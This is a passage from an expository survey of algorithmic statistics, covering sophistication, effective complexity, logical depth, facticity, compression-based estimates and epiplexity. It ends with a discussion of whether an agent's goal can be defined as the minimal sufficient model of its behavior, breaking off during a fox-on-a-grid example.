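The first r digits of N also determine which programs shorter than about r bits halt. Let the list grow until its length reaches the number formed by the first r digits of N followed by zeros. Fewer than 2^(m−r) strings then remain to be added. Suppose a program q, shorter than r bits by more than a multiple of log m, is still running and halts later. Once it has halted, take the first 2^(m−r) strings that are not yet on the list. Each can be described by q and a number of m − r bits, which together take fewer than m bits. All of these strings must therefore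 join the list, but fewer than 2^(m−r) can. So any program this short that is still running when the list reaches that length will never halt.

The reverse also holds. Asking whether the list ever reaches a length specified by its r leading digits amounts to asking whether a program of about r bits halts. The digits of N and the answers to the halting problem are therefore nearly interchangeable, and the choice of m makes little difference.

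For the million-bit string x with K(x) = 600,000, the 500,000-bit model consists of the first 500,000 digits of N. If another string has K = 800,000 and also needs a 500,000-bit model, the two models contain the same information, apart from terms of order log n, even if one string encodes a fox's movements and the other a symphony. Choosing a different minimal sufficient model does not avoid this problem, since it would contain nearly the same halting information.

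x does contain this information, since anyone who has x and knows K(x) can run the list until x appears and read off the digits. The objection is that we learn nothing from it about what distinguishes x from other strings with the same two numbers. For example, a zoologist looking for the regularities in a fox's record would learn which programs halt but nothing about foxes.

The blocks also give odd results for ordinary strings. One example is the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, for which K is 484. A fast program can produce it from a short description, so it should appear early on the list, and a few digits of N are enough to locate its block. The model part is about 9 bits for the number 484, plus those few digits and the instructions for making the list. This can be shorter than the 20 bits for the set of strings with 100 ones, but the block does not show that ones are rare. An earlier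 section excluded the complete list as a model because no short program can determine when to stop, but that rule does not exclude an early block, whose program stops after a stated number of strings.

### Slow programs and logical depth

Strings with halting information in their models also take a very long time to compute from short descriptions. Bennett first considered defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program. As Semenov and colleagues recount, he saw that a slightly longer program might run much faster, so a tiny change in the string could change its depth enormously. He therefore added a significance level z. The logical depth of x at level z is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most z bits longer than the shortest one.

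The main theorem of Ay and colleagues connects logical depth to effective complexity. It uses C(x), a version of K in which programs need not mark their own end. The threshold for effective complexity is K(C(x)), the number of bits needed to state the number C(x). For a million-bit string, this is about 20 bits plus overhead. The theorem holds for any increasing computable function f, such as a tower of exponents of height n. If the effective complexity of x exceeds the threshold by more than the number of bits needed to describe f and z, plus a constant, then the logical depth of x at level z is greater than f(C(x)). The slack Δ must also be large enough to cover those bits and the constant.

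The proof uses an ensemble much like the early blocks. Suppose that a nearly shortest program for x halts within f(C(x) + z) steps. The ensemble gives equal probability to every string that some program of at most C(x) + z bits produces within that time. Describing it requires only C(x), z and f, and its entropy is less than C(x) + z + 1. If x meets a technical condition, which incompressible strings do, the total information is close enough to K(x) for the ensemble to qualify. The effective complexity of x is then at most the few bits needed to describe the ensemble. So if the effective complexity is larger, no such fast program exists.

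Ay and colleagues compare the threshold to a phase transition. Depth must be enormous above it but can be very small below it. Incompressible strings are just below the threshold, and a program that copies out their bits produces them in about n steps. If the scientist imposes a constraint set, the threshold rises by the number of bits needed to describe the constraint.

The theorem can also be read as a criticism of the measure. Gell-Mann wanted effective complexity to be high for the plot of a complex novel. But if some nearly shortest program can print the novel's text in a number of steps bounded by a tower of exponents, the text's effective complexity is a few dozen bits plus a constant. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to choose a slack too small for the theorem to apply. Ay and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how useful effective complexity would be for studying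 natural systems.

The earlier result of Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues relates sophistication to logical depth more precisely. If a string has sophistication k, its logical depth is about B(k), the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. The converse also holds, and both directions have errors of order log n in k and in the slack. The million-bit string x takes about B(500,000) steps to produce at a slack of 1,500 bits, and about B(1,000) at 2,500 bits, which is still far beyond any practical computation.

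The main theorem of algorithmic statistics, as Semenov and colleagues call it, combines this result with the one on randomness deficiency from the previous section. The structure function, the smallest randomness deficiencies and the lengths of the shortest time-limited programs all give the same curve for x, in suitable coordinates and up to terms of order log n. Kolmogorov had suggested all three approaches, so Semenov and colleagues think the equivalence deserves to be called his last discovery, although nobody knows whether he suspected it.

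### How rarely such strings arise

Whether non-stochastic strings occur in nature is a philosophical question, but several theorems suggest that they arise very rarely. A string drawn at random from a simple distribution is almost certainly stochastic, because atypical outcomes of any distribution are rare.

A simple procedure that always halts can't turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one either. Suppose a zoologist extracts only the hours of hunting from a fox's full log. Applying the same procedure to every member of a good model for the log gives a good model for the extract. Vereshchagin and Shen show that α and β grow by at most the length of the procedure plus a constant.

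The condition that the procedure always halts is essential. The shortest program for a non-stochastic string is incompressible and therefore stochastic, and a universal computer turns it into the non-stochastic string. But a computer that runs a random program will hardly ever do this. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the n-bit strings that are not (α, α)-stochastic have a combined universal probability of at most

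2^(−α + O(log n)),

where O(log n) stands for a term of at most a constant times log n. Up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm, this also limits the probability that a given randomized algorithm outputs such a string. For a million bits and α = 1,000, the bound is 2^−900 if the logarithmic term is 100 bits.

The proof uses one model that suits almost all strings. Suppose ω is the total universal probability of the n-bit strings. A computer can approximate this probability from below, raising its estimate for each string as it finds new programs. Given the first α digits of ω, it can stop when the running total has nearly reached that value. The resulting distribution takes about α bits to describe and omits probability of order 2^−α. Any string that has received at least half of its final probability by then has a deficiency of at most about α. The remaining strings together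 have at most twice the omitted probability. Bauwens noticed that a family of such distributions reduces the deficiency to order log n.

Leonid Levin gave a more general explanation. There is only a small chance of producing a string with much information about any fixed sequence, such as the answers to the halting problem. He told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he had never published on the topic because he did not believe strings with much information about the halting problem could exist in the world. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) gives a theorem that every non-stochastic string has a lot of information about one particular string of halting information. It also shows that mathematicians who care only about the complexities of strings and their combinations lose little by ignoring non-stochastic strings, because for any group of strings there is a stochastic group with nearly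 the same complexities.

This is a good answer to the worry that a fox's record might contain half a million bits of halting information, but it assumes that the fox and its surroundings amount to a randomized computation with a fairly short description. The description has to be short because a long enough program can print any string. Whether it is short is a question about the physical world that no theorem can settle. The rarity bounds also don't help with the other oddity, which is that the simplest model of an ordinary string can still be a generic block or ensemble that doesn't describe the string's particular patterns.

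### Underfitting and overfitting

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argued that the trouble is more general. They use "sophistication" to refer to the whole family of measures. In slides on the same work, *The problem of Sophistication*, they use television broadcasts to illustrate the purpose of such a measure. A repeating pattern has very low K and white noise has very high K, but nobody would watch either for long. A measure of structure should respond to the landscapes, faces, dialogue and plot twists of a program that people watch.

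They require that such a measure capture structural information, and that neither its value nor its difference from K(x) have an upper limit. They also require that changing the universal computer change its value by no more than a constant, as with K. The last requirement matters most to them, because without it one computes an arbitrary function instead of measuring a property of the data.

Underfitting occurs when too much information goes into the data part. Bloem and colleagues use a time-limited universal program like the one described earlier. It runs its input p for at most A(p) steps, where A is the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows extremely fast. They show that on some universal computers this program is always the model that determines the sophistication of an ordinary string. The dialogue and plot twists then go into the data part. Only information that would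 probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack can raise the string's sophistication.

The special computers are needed only if the slack is small. On any computer, the time-limited program has some fixed length, perhaps a few hundred bits. Once the slack exceeds this length by a suitable constant, the program is a good enough model for every ordinary string, so no ordinary string can have a sophistication above the program's length. The theorem of Ay and colleagues describes the same effect for ensembles.

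Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which the model part contains accidental details. The set {x} always gives a two-part description of nearly minimal length, but authors had assumed that a simpler model would also qualify. Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal computers {x} gives a shorter description than every other kind of model, by as many bits as one likes. For example, an ordinary computer's programming language can be changed so that programs for one-member sets begin with a 1, and programs for all other sets begin with 50 zeros and a 1. The new computer is still universal, and K changes by at most a constant. But for the string with 100 ones, the total for the 20-bit set is now about 50 bits higher than the total for {x}. With a slack of 10 bits, the sophistication rises from 20 to about 484 bits. For a million coin tosses, it rises from almost nothing to about a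 million bits.

A defender might choose the computer first and then set the slack larger than any such penalty. That prevents overfitting on that computer, but a large slack makes underfitting more likely. A slack that grows with log n eventually exceeds every constant penalty, but it also eventually admits the time-limited universal program for all ordinary strings. The defender could instead insist on a natural computer, without artificial penalties. This seems reasonable in practice, but someone then has to judge which computers are natural, and the value is only as objective as that judgment.

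Bloem and colleagues find that underfitting affects all known variants of sophistication and overfitting affects almost all. Coarse sophistication appears to avoid overfitting because it adds up lengths in bits instead of applying a cutoff. A 50-bit penalty on a model can raise the sum by at most about 100 bits.

They also describe a difficulty affecting only the definitions that take the model's length directly from the shortest program. A universal computer may encode its models very wastefully. In their example, it identifies the i-th Turing machine by 2^i zeros, so a machine with a 400-bit description would need more zeros than the observable universe could store. K hardly changes, since a shortest program can begin by selecting a more efficient universal machine, but the measured length of the model becomes meaningless. Using K(f) as the length of a model f solves this problem, but the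 other two remain because even a constant change in K(f) can move a model across the cutoff.

The paper concludes that sophistication may be impossible to quantify objectively. The slides go a little further and call an unambiguous separation of structural from incidental information a "lost cause", though Bloem and colleagues describe their arguments for this as informal and would be happy to be proved wrong. The constructions show that existing definitions fail the stated requirements, but they do not rule out a better definition.

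Bloem's doctoral thesis, *Single sample statistics* (2016), asks more broadly what we can learn about a source from one example of its output, and what we must assume about the source to learn about its structure. There is only one Internet, for instance, and only one climate system. The zoologist with a single log has the same problem, and Kolmogorov's proposal was attractive because it seemed to need hardly any assumptions.

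### Strong models and normal strings

In 2015, Nikolai Vereshchagin published a condition intended to exclude models made of halting information. It requires that a short program that halts on every input be able to compute the model from x. Running the list until x appears finds the block that contains x, but this procedure runs forever on a string that never appears. A model that meets the condition is called a strong model for x.

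The set of 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones is strong, because a program can count the ones in any string and then describe all strings of the same length with the same count. The set {x} is also strong. The block behind a 500,000-bit model can fail to be strong, since the obvious way of finding it does not always halt. For the zoologist, this means that a short procedure that is certain to finish can extract from the record whatever a strong model contains.

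The repair has a drawback for what Vereshchagin called "strange" strings. He proved that there are strings whose simplest strong sufficient model is far more complex than their simplest sufficient model, so the stricter definition gives them a much higher value. Because the model {y} is strong, the stricter definition also does not lower the value for the million-bit string y, whose only good models have about 500,000 bits.

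Requiring models to be strong does not prevent underfitting either. Any model with a short description is strong, because a short program can ignore x and print that description. This includes generic models such as the early block for the string with 100 ones.

Alexey Milovanov studied normal strings, whose sophistication is nearly the same with or without Vereshchagin's requirement that models be strong. A string is normal if, at each level of complexity, at least one of its best models is strong, allowing for small errors. Milovanov showed that normal strings can have structure functions of every possible shape, within an error that is small compared with the length of the string. He also showed that the best strong models of a normal string are themselves normal, so one can analyze the model in the same way as the data.

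Because every shape is possible, some normal strings are non-stochastic and some have a sophistication that changes sharply with the slack, so normality doesn't remove the earlier difficulties. Checking whether a given record is normal is also hard, because the definition refers to the best models at every level of complexity, and no program can identify them in general.

### Facticity

Pieter Adriaans proposed a measure without any slack in *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012), before he joined Bloem and de Rooij in their criticism. The measure uses only the two-part descriptions of x that have exactly the minimal length. Each consists of an index i, which names a Turing machine, and an input p for that machine. The facticity of x is the length of the shortest index among these descriptions.

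The index, unlike the input, must mark its own end, so an index of |i| bits takes up |i| + 2 log|i| + 1 bits in the description. For the string with 100 ones, this adds about 10 bits to a 20-bit model and 19 bits to a 484-bit one, which gives the shorter model an advantage of about 9 bits without anyone having to choose a slack.

Adriaans proves that facticity is zero for a random string and between zero and |x|/2 plus a constant for a compressible string x. The upper limit comes from a machine that swaps the index and the input. If the index is much longer than the input, swapping them takes fewer bits because the shorter piece then carries the end marker. He concludes that facticity extracts all the model information from a string and nothing more. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because the limit of one half depends on how many bits it takes to mark where a piece ends,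 and a value within the right range could still come from the wrong model.

The definition does not require machines to halt on every input, so it needs another way to handle universal machines. One form of this difficulty, which Gell-Mann called the nickname problem, is that a computer might give a universal machine a one-bit index, making that machine the best model of everything. Adriaans assumes a faithful index, in which the length of each machine's index equals its complexity up to a constant. He proves that such an index exists but that no program can compute it. The assumption may not be enough, because a universal machine's complexity is itself a constant, which a different reference computer can make very small.

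Adriaans shows that a description consisting of an index alone, with no input, can be the shortest only up to a certain length. Beyond that length, it is shorter to name a universal machine and give it the old index as input. If the universal machine had a 10-bit index, this would happen at about 300 bits. The old index, which had counted as pure model, then counts as pure data, although the string has not changed.

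Adriaans also discusses whether the models correspond to anything a person would recognize. If the only data describe one three-legged horse, the model may well include the number three, although horses normally have four legs. He accepts this because nothing in the data suggests a fourth leg. Likewise, if a fox limped throughout the zoologist's recording, its model would include the limp.

Finally, he suggests that some processes never settle into one model. He thinks both K and facticity can keep growing in learning, game playing and evolution, so any model that fits the data now will fail at least partly later. An animal that behaved this way would have no final model, so a longer record would not help the zoologist find one.

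Facticity removes the slack from the definition, but its value still depends on the choice of computer. Three years after proposing it, Adriaans coauthored the work that found serious problems with every published proposal, and the slides include facticity in their list.

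## Versions that can be computed, from file compressors to bounded observers, 2006 to 2026

No program computes sophistication or effective complexity, so anyone who wants a number for an actual record has to use an approximation. A file compressor can replace the shortest program, but it gives only an upper limit on K, and for the digits of π that limit is close to the full length. A narrow class of models can replace the class of all finite sets, but it misses any regularity its models can't express. A time limit can exclude programs that run too long, but the result then depends on how much computing the observer can do.

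### Removing noise with a file compressor

In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* (2006), de Rooij and Vitányi used a compressor and a narrow class of models to draw approximate versions of Kolmogorov's curve for small pictures and a passage of text. Their model for a black-and-white picture *x* consists of a simpler picture *y* and a number *a*, which together specify the set of all pictures that differ from *y* in exactly *a* pixels. The full description of *x* consists of the compressed form of *y*, a few bits for *a*, and the index of *x* in the set. For each compressed size, they looked for the *y* closest to *x*. The *y* that gives the shortest full description serves as the minimal sufficient model and is also a cleaned-up version of *x*. For gray pictures and text they used other distances, such as the number of letters one must insert, delete or change.

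Finding the best y by trying every candidate was practical only for objects that compress to about 25 bits, and improving one candidate step by step soon got stuck. De Rooij and Vitányi therefore used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, creates new ones by randomly changing and splicing existing ones, and tends to drop any that are worse than another on both size and distance. Even so, an object with a compressed size of 20,000 bits took weeks on a desktop computer.

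The method worked best on a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a cross with 377 of its 4,096 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to about 3,179 bits. The selected model compressed to 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in only 3 pixels. A simple alternative, which flips a pixel if at least five of its eight neighbors have the other color, left 40 wrong pixels, all but one near the edges of the cross. This alternative uses only a pixel's immediate neighbors, while a compressor can take advantage of a long straight line.

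The text was a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random errors, and the selected model still had 46. It corrected 26 errors, introduced 4, and replaced 22 others with different errors. For example, "JeaFned", a corruption of "learned", became "yearned". For a gray picture of a mouse, no simpler picture led to a description as short as the original's, so by this measure the picture contained hardly any noise. After noise was added to the mouse picture, the selected model was too simple and lost some patches of light and dark.

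In theory, the total length falls to K(x) and stays level, but in these experiments it tended to rise again after its minimum because the compressor compressed noise poorly. It used 2,736 bits for the pattern of inverted pixels in the cross, although an index for such a pattern takes only about 1,810. Describing the noisy cross by a clean cross and an index therefore takes about 2,100 bits, some 1,100 fewer than compressing it directly.

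This flaw is convenient because it gives the curve a distinct lowest point, so nobody has to choose a slack. But the position of that point depends on the compressor's weaknesses as well as on the picture. The simplest models of the mouse were made of rectangles, probably because the compressor encodes rectangles in fewer bits than circles. This is a practical example of the dependence on the computer that troubled Bloem and colleagues.

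The division also depends on what the describer already knows. De Rooij and Vitányi gave the compressor other parts of Wilde's novel as background and measured how many additional bits the passage needed.

| Background text | Original passage (bits) | Corrupted passage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,344 | 3,835 |
| Rest of chapters 1 and 2 | 1,746 | 3,235 |
| Rest of the novel | 1,514 | 3,366 |

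The errors add 491 bits when the compressor has no background text and 1,852 when it has the rest of the novel, because it can then encode ordinary English in few bits but not the misprints. A zoologist who had studied many foxes would have a similar advantage in separating a new fox's habits from recording errors.

### The coffee automaton

A cup of coffee with cream poured in starts as two plain layers and ends as a uniform mixture. Both states are easy to describe, but the tendrils that form in between are not. Entropy increases throughout, so it cannot measure this rise and fall in complexity. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) looked for a measure that could, and tested it on a simulated cup.

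Their cup is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting model, each cell holds one particle, and at each step a cream particle swaps places with a neighboring coffee particle. In the non-interacting model, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

To estimate structure, Aaronson and colleagues replaced each cell with the average of the square of cells around it and sorted the averages into three classes: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They then compressed the smoothed grid with gzip, a common compression program, and used the size of the resulting file as the grid's "apparent complexity". They estimated entropy from the compressed size of the original grid.

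The smoothed grid acts as a model because it specifies the set of all grids that look the same after smoothing. Choosing in advance how to smooth decides what counts as noise, as an earlier section noted. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledged this but gave physical reasons for their choice. Particles affect only their neighbors, so averaging over nearby cells is more natural than averaging over scattered ones, and people observe large features more easily than small ones. They had first tried an algorithm that searches directly for a two-part description, with a codebook as the model part. Its results were noisy and showed no trend, perhaps because it ignored the grid's two dimensions.

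In both versions of the cup, apparent complexity rose and then fell while the entropy estimate increased. The peak in apparent complexity grew in proportion to the side of the grid. The maximum entropy and the time needed to reach the complexity peak both grew in proportion to the number of cells, which is the square of the side.

Part of this result was an artifact. When the smoothed grid shades gradually from cream to coffee, some rows lie near the boundary between two classes, and tiny fluctuations push their cells to one side or the other. The file has to record which side each cell falls on, which makes a simple gradient look complicated. Aaronson and colleagues reduced the problem by using seven classes and reassigning cells to the most common class in their row if they were one class away from it. The peak remained in the interacting model, but the curve of the non-interacting model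 flattened to a lower value.

They also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. Since the particles move independently, the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. In a large enough square, the actual amount is almost certain to be close to the expected amount. After small corrections, one can then compute the whole smoothed picture from the side n of the grid and the number of steps t. Its complexity is therefore at most log n + log t plus a constant.

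However, with ten shades of gray on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, squares are "large enough" for the proof only if they are much more than 55 cells wide, so the evidence for grids of that size is mainly numerical. There is no proof for the interacting cup. Compression gives only upper limits on complexity, and a better compressor might find a short description of the tendrils, so Aaronson and colleagues left the rise in complexity as an open problem.

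### Why the cup has almost no sophistication

Sophistication itself would not have shown the rise and fall, even if someone could compute it. Aaronson and colleagues gave an argument that applies to any short program that uses random numbers. Let x be the program's output, and take the set of all outputs about as probable as x. Then x is almost certainly typical of this set. Specifying the set requires the program, the length of x, a rough value for the probability and, for a simulation such as the cup, the number of steps t.

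The number t takes about log t bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. The length and the probability add terms of order log n for an n-bit state. The sophistication of the cup therefore stays around log t plus small terms, even when the tendrils are most intricate. In this two-part description, the positions of the tendrils belong to the data part.

The argument ignores computing time. Listing all grids with about the same probability requires following an enormous number of random histories. The argument fails if the program that lists the set has to be fast, so Aaronson and colleagues suggested limiting the resources of both that program and the one that finds x in the set. They regarded their own measure as an extreme case of such a limit, because it allows only one model for each grid. The result can be higher or lower than the true sophistication.

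### Epiplexity

A time limit has to go in the right place. The obvious approach is to replace K(x) in Koppel's definition by the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains why this fails. The time-limited universal program of earlier sections was a good enough model only for ordinary strings, but here it is one for every string, because the shortest fast program for x can always serve as its data. (The proof requires a slack at least as large as the universal program, although the lemma claims the result for any slack.)

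The alternative is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Its models are probability distributions, and each model's program must be able, within T steps, to compute the probability of any given string and to draw a random sample. The data are a random variable X instead of a single string. Let P\* be the program that minimizes

|P| + the average of log 1/P(X),

with ties going to the shortest program. The epiplexity of X is the length of P\*, and its time-bounded entropy is the average of log 1/P\*(X). These are the model part and the data part of the best description that an observer with T steps can use.

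Requiring that probabilities be computed quickly rules out the universal program, because finding the probability that a random input makes it print x would require trying a vast number of inputs. Exponential time would be enough to do this, and the old problem could then return.

Random variables require probabilities, which Kolmogorov had wanted to avoid. In practice, researchers treat a large data set as many independent samples from one source. A zoologist could treat each day in the fox's log as a sample, but a fox's routine changes as its cubs grow, so the days are not independent samples from one source.

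Epiplexity also has no slack, so a one-bit difference in the totals can determine whether a long model or a short one is chosen, as in Gell-Mann and Lloyd's 1996 rule. Averaging over many samples helps, because a model that memorizes one sample predicts the others badly, but two general models can still have almost equal totals.

The definition gives sensible results for pseudorandom generators, which turn a short secret seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, K is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. For an observer limited to polynomial time in the string's length, the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. These figures are only an illustration, because the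 theorem is about how the quantities behave as the lengths grow.

Proving that high epiplexity exists is harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that some random variables on n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound is far below the nearly n bits of sophistication that the most sophisticated strings have, and below what the paper's estimates for natural data suggest.

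### Estimating epiplexity with neural networks

Nobody can search all fast programs, so the estimates use neural networks as models and measure how much information training adds to them. Counting the bits needed to store every parameter would greatly overstate what a network has learned, because a large network trained on little data still contains mostly random initial values.

The simpler method uses the network's loss, the number of bits it needs to encode the next symbol. The method adds up the loss during training and subtracts the bits the finished network would have needed for the same data. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over the first million symbols and then stays there, the average excess over those symbols is one bit, so the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is zero for coin tosses, because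 the loss never falls, and small for a repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

This method is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which does not give an upper limit on the difference, and it does not guarantee that anyone could reconstruct the network within the time allowed. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on samples drawn from the first, the teacher. Encoding each sample takes roughly as many bits as the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, and the total is the length of an actual code for the student. The stricter method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar data sets in the same way, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the numbers of bits.

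One experiment used cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, all about equally short. The networks saw random rows of 64 cells and had to predict what each row would be 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they soon predicted almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. An observer with enough time could simulate any of the three rules with a short program.

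The order of the data also mattered. Networks learned from chess games recorded with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the task harder, because the moves are difficult to infer from the position, whereas the position is easy to derive from the moves. The harder order gave higher epiplexity and entropy, but the gap disappeared when little computation was available. In later tests, networks trained in the harder order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that they had learned something reusable, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

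A comparison of natural data used networks with up to 160 million adjustable numbers and a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, and a collection of small images had the lowest. More than 99 percent of the information in the images counted as random, much of it the exact values of pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

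Estimates of epiplexity grow with the amount of data. Grassberger had complained that sophistication does too, but epiplexity grows much faster. If the loss follows the usual power laws and computing power is not the limit, epiplexity is proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the size of the data set and β describes how quickly the loss falls as training data increase. With β = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, ten times as much data gives about five times the epiplexity. By comparison, ten times as many tosses of a biased coin add less than two bits to the model.

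### What more computing time would change

A model can contain structure that the source never used. In one experiment, a source generated a sequence from a table of probabilities for eight symbols, and a network received the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, the network had to use that part and infer the rest from the sequence, although the source only looked up values. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. Similarly, a zoologist's model of a fox may include methods for working out what the fox already knows.

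More computing time usually increases the measured amount of structure, but it can also reduce it. With rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly. As computing increased, they apparently learned more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide, and epiplexity rose. Other networks could write out the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computing, these networks gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

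In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) studied whether an observer can tell if such a discovery is still to come. They tracked the best two-part description as the permitted model grows, assuming that the string comes from a very general prior distribution, such as one that favors strings with short programs. Under this assumption, the chance of a further improvement roughly halves with each bit of model complexity since the last improvement. If the best model of a million-bit log has 200 bits and no model of up to 300 bits improves on it, the chance is about 2^−100, multiplied by a factor that can grow as a power of the log's length, n. The estimate is therefore not very informative until the gap is much larger than log₂ n, which is about 20 here.

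Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments with three simple universal computing systems agree with the theory. The theory converts model complexity into running time through the function B(k) from earlier sections, and they acknowledge that most of these times are physically unattainable. Under another prior, which penalizes long running times, the expected improvement is practically zero. Assumptions about the source therefore partly determine whether a long wait without progress means there is nothing left to find.

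With a time limit, the regular part of a record depends on the observer's computing time as well as on the record. An observer with unlimited time can describe a record of perfect chess with a short program that contains the rules and searches every possible continuation. An observer with limited time needs knowledge of openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, stores megabytes of such knowledge. Both descriptions fit the same games, but the time-limited observer's description has a much longer model part.

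This dependence on the observer is easier to state than the one McAllister criticized, because a time limit is a number of steps and does not refer to anyone's interests. Two zoologists with the same log can still correctly report different amounts of structure. For example, one with a faster computer might be able to replace a long list of the fox's habits with a short rule that takes a lot of computation to apply.

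## Can a goal be identified with the regular part of behavior?

The proposal is to write an agent's behavior as one string, find the minimal sufficient model of that string, and call the model the agent's goal. The data part would hold the agent's deviations from its goal, such as slips, detours and choices between options it was indifferent to. For a fox that keeps returning to one den, the model part would specify the den and the data part would list the fox's wrong turns.

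A search found no published work that applies sophistication to goals in this way, but several authors have used related ideas. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by goal complexity, on a scale from no goal to unbounded complexity. It relates goal complexity to the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. This is K applied to a goal that someone has already identified.

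Adam Shimi comes closer in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. He defines a goal as a function that assigns to each environment the states the agent should reach. He allows only goals with a lower K than the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). Otherwise, one could run any policy and call the states the agent reaches its goal, and every agent would achieve its goal perfectly. The condition makes a goal a compressed description of behavior, but not necessarily the minimal sufficient model. Shimi acknowledges that he has not shown his statistics to be sufficient.

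### Goals as short descriptions

The best case for the proposal comes from Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), a post in Shimi's exploratory sequence *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020). Campolo starts with an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe equally well. One searches through possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. If someone changed the rules for winning, the searching program would still win, but the table would be useless. Shah counts this ability to generalize as part of having a goal.

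The two programs make the same move in every position, so they have the same behavior string. Any measure computed from that string, including sophistication, is therefore the same for both. The difference between them shows only in a record that also covers games with other rules.

Campolo therefore looks at how the description of a policy grows with the environment. In a maze of 1,024 cells with four possible moves in each, a table that lists an arbitrary move for every cell takes 2,048 bits, even given a map. An agent could instead learn its policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to collect as much reward as possible. Here the reward is 1 at the exit and the same small negative number everywhere else. A short procedure can find the exit on the map, and the learning algorithm has a fixed length, so the resulting policy has a short description given the map. The same description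 also works for a larger maze, whereas the table needs a new entry for every new cell. Saying that an agent's goal is to get out of mazes likewise describes its policies in many environments in a few words.

Every policy maximizes some reward function, because one can always write a function that rewards the agent for exactly the actions it takes. Campolo therefore requires the reward function to be simple compared with the environment. A reward function whose values follow no pattern takes about as many bits to state as the table.

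Campolo also considers agents that pursue a goal loosely. A quantilizer ranks its options by how well they serve a goal, then picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. Since this hardly lengthens the agent's description, Campolo regards a quantilizer and an agent that takes the best option as having more or less the same goal and differing in how directly they pursue it. This fits the two-part description well, because the ranking stays in the model part while the random choices go in the data part. If a quantilizer picks from the top tenth of 1,000 options, each choice adds about 6.6 bits to the data part.

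Shah agreed that a short description is one aspect of goal-directedness but argued that it is not sufficient. A policy that always takes action A has an extremely short description, and he would not call it goal-directed. Campolo accepted this, mainly because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still take action A when something goes wrong. But Campolo added that one could still interpret action A as the agent's goal and say the agent lacks robustness. That reading would also give a jammed door the goal of staying shut, so the word "goal" would exclude almost nothing. Another suggestion in the discussion was to count only goals that concern the world beyond the agent's own output. Campolo found this useful for excluding the example but did not think that goals, understood as short descriptions, had to be part of the world.

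One way to exclude the jammed door is to compare two kinds of description. *Agents and Devices* (2018) calculates how probable a trajectory is if it comes from a device, which reacts to its immediate situation, and if it comes from an agent, which pursues a goal. A higher probability corresponds to a shorter code, so the method therefore compares the lengths of two descriptions. It classifies running in circles as the behavior of a device because simple immediate reactions explain it. In the maze, "always go north" takes 2 bits as a reaction. Heading for one particular cell takes 10 bits as a goal but up to 2,048 bits as a table of reactions. The test works because its models were built to distinguish agents from devices. Sophistication uses a single class of models and does not label any of them as goals.

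Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence, which Campolo mentions in an appendix, handles the example differently. Roughly, a policy scores highly if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well is much more complex than the goal and the assumptions about the world combined. Her measure of complexity also accounts for computing resources. A policy that always takes action A is about as simple as the goal of taking action A, so it scores close to zero.

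### A fox on a grid

An example shows what the proposal gets right. Suppose a zoologist has a map of 32 by 32 cells and a record of 10,000 moves by a fox, each north, south, east or west. The moves make up 400 trips from various starting cells to the same target, in row 29 and column 4. The fox first moves east or west until it is in the right column and then north or south. On 5 percent of its moves, it goes in one of the other three directions at random. The zoologist already has the map and the starting cells, so the description doesn't need to include them.

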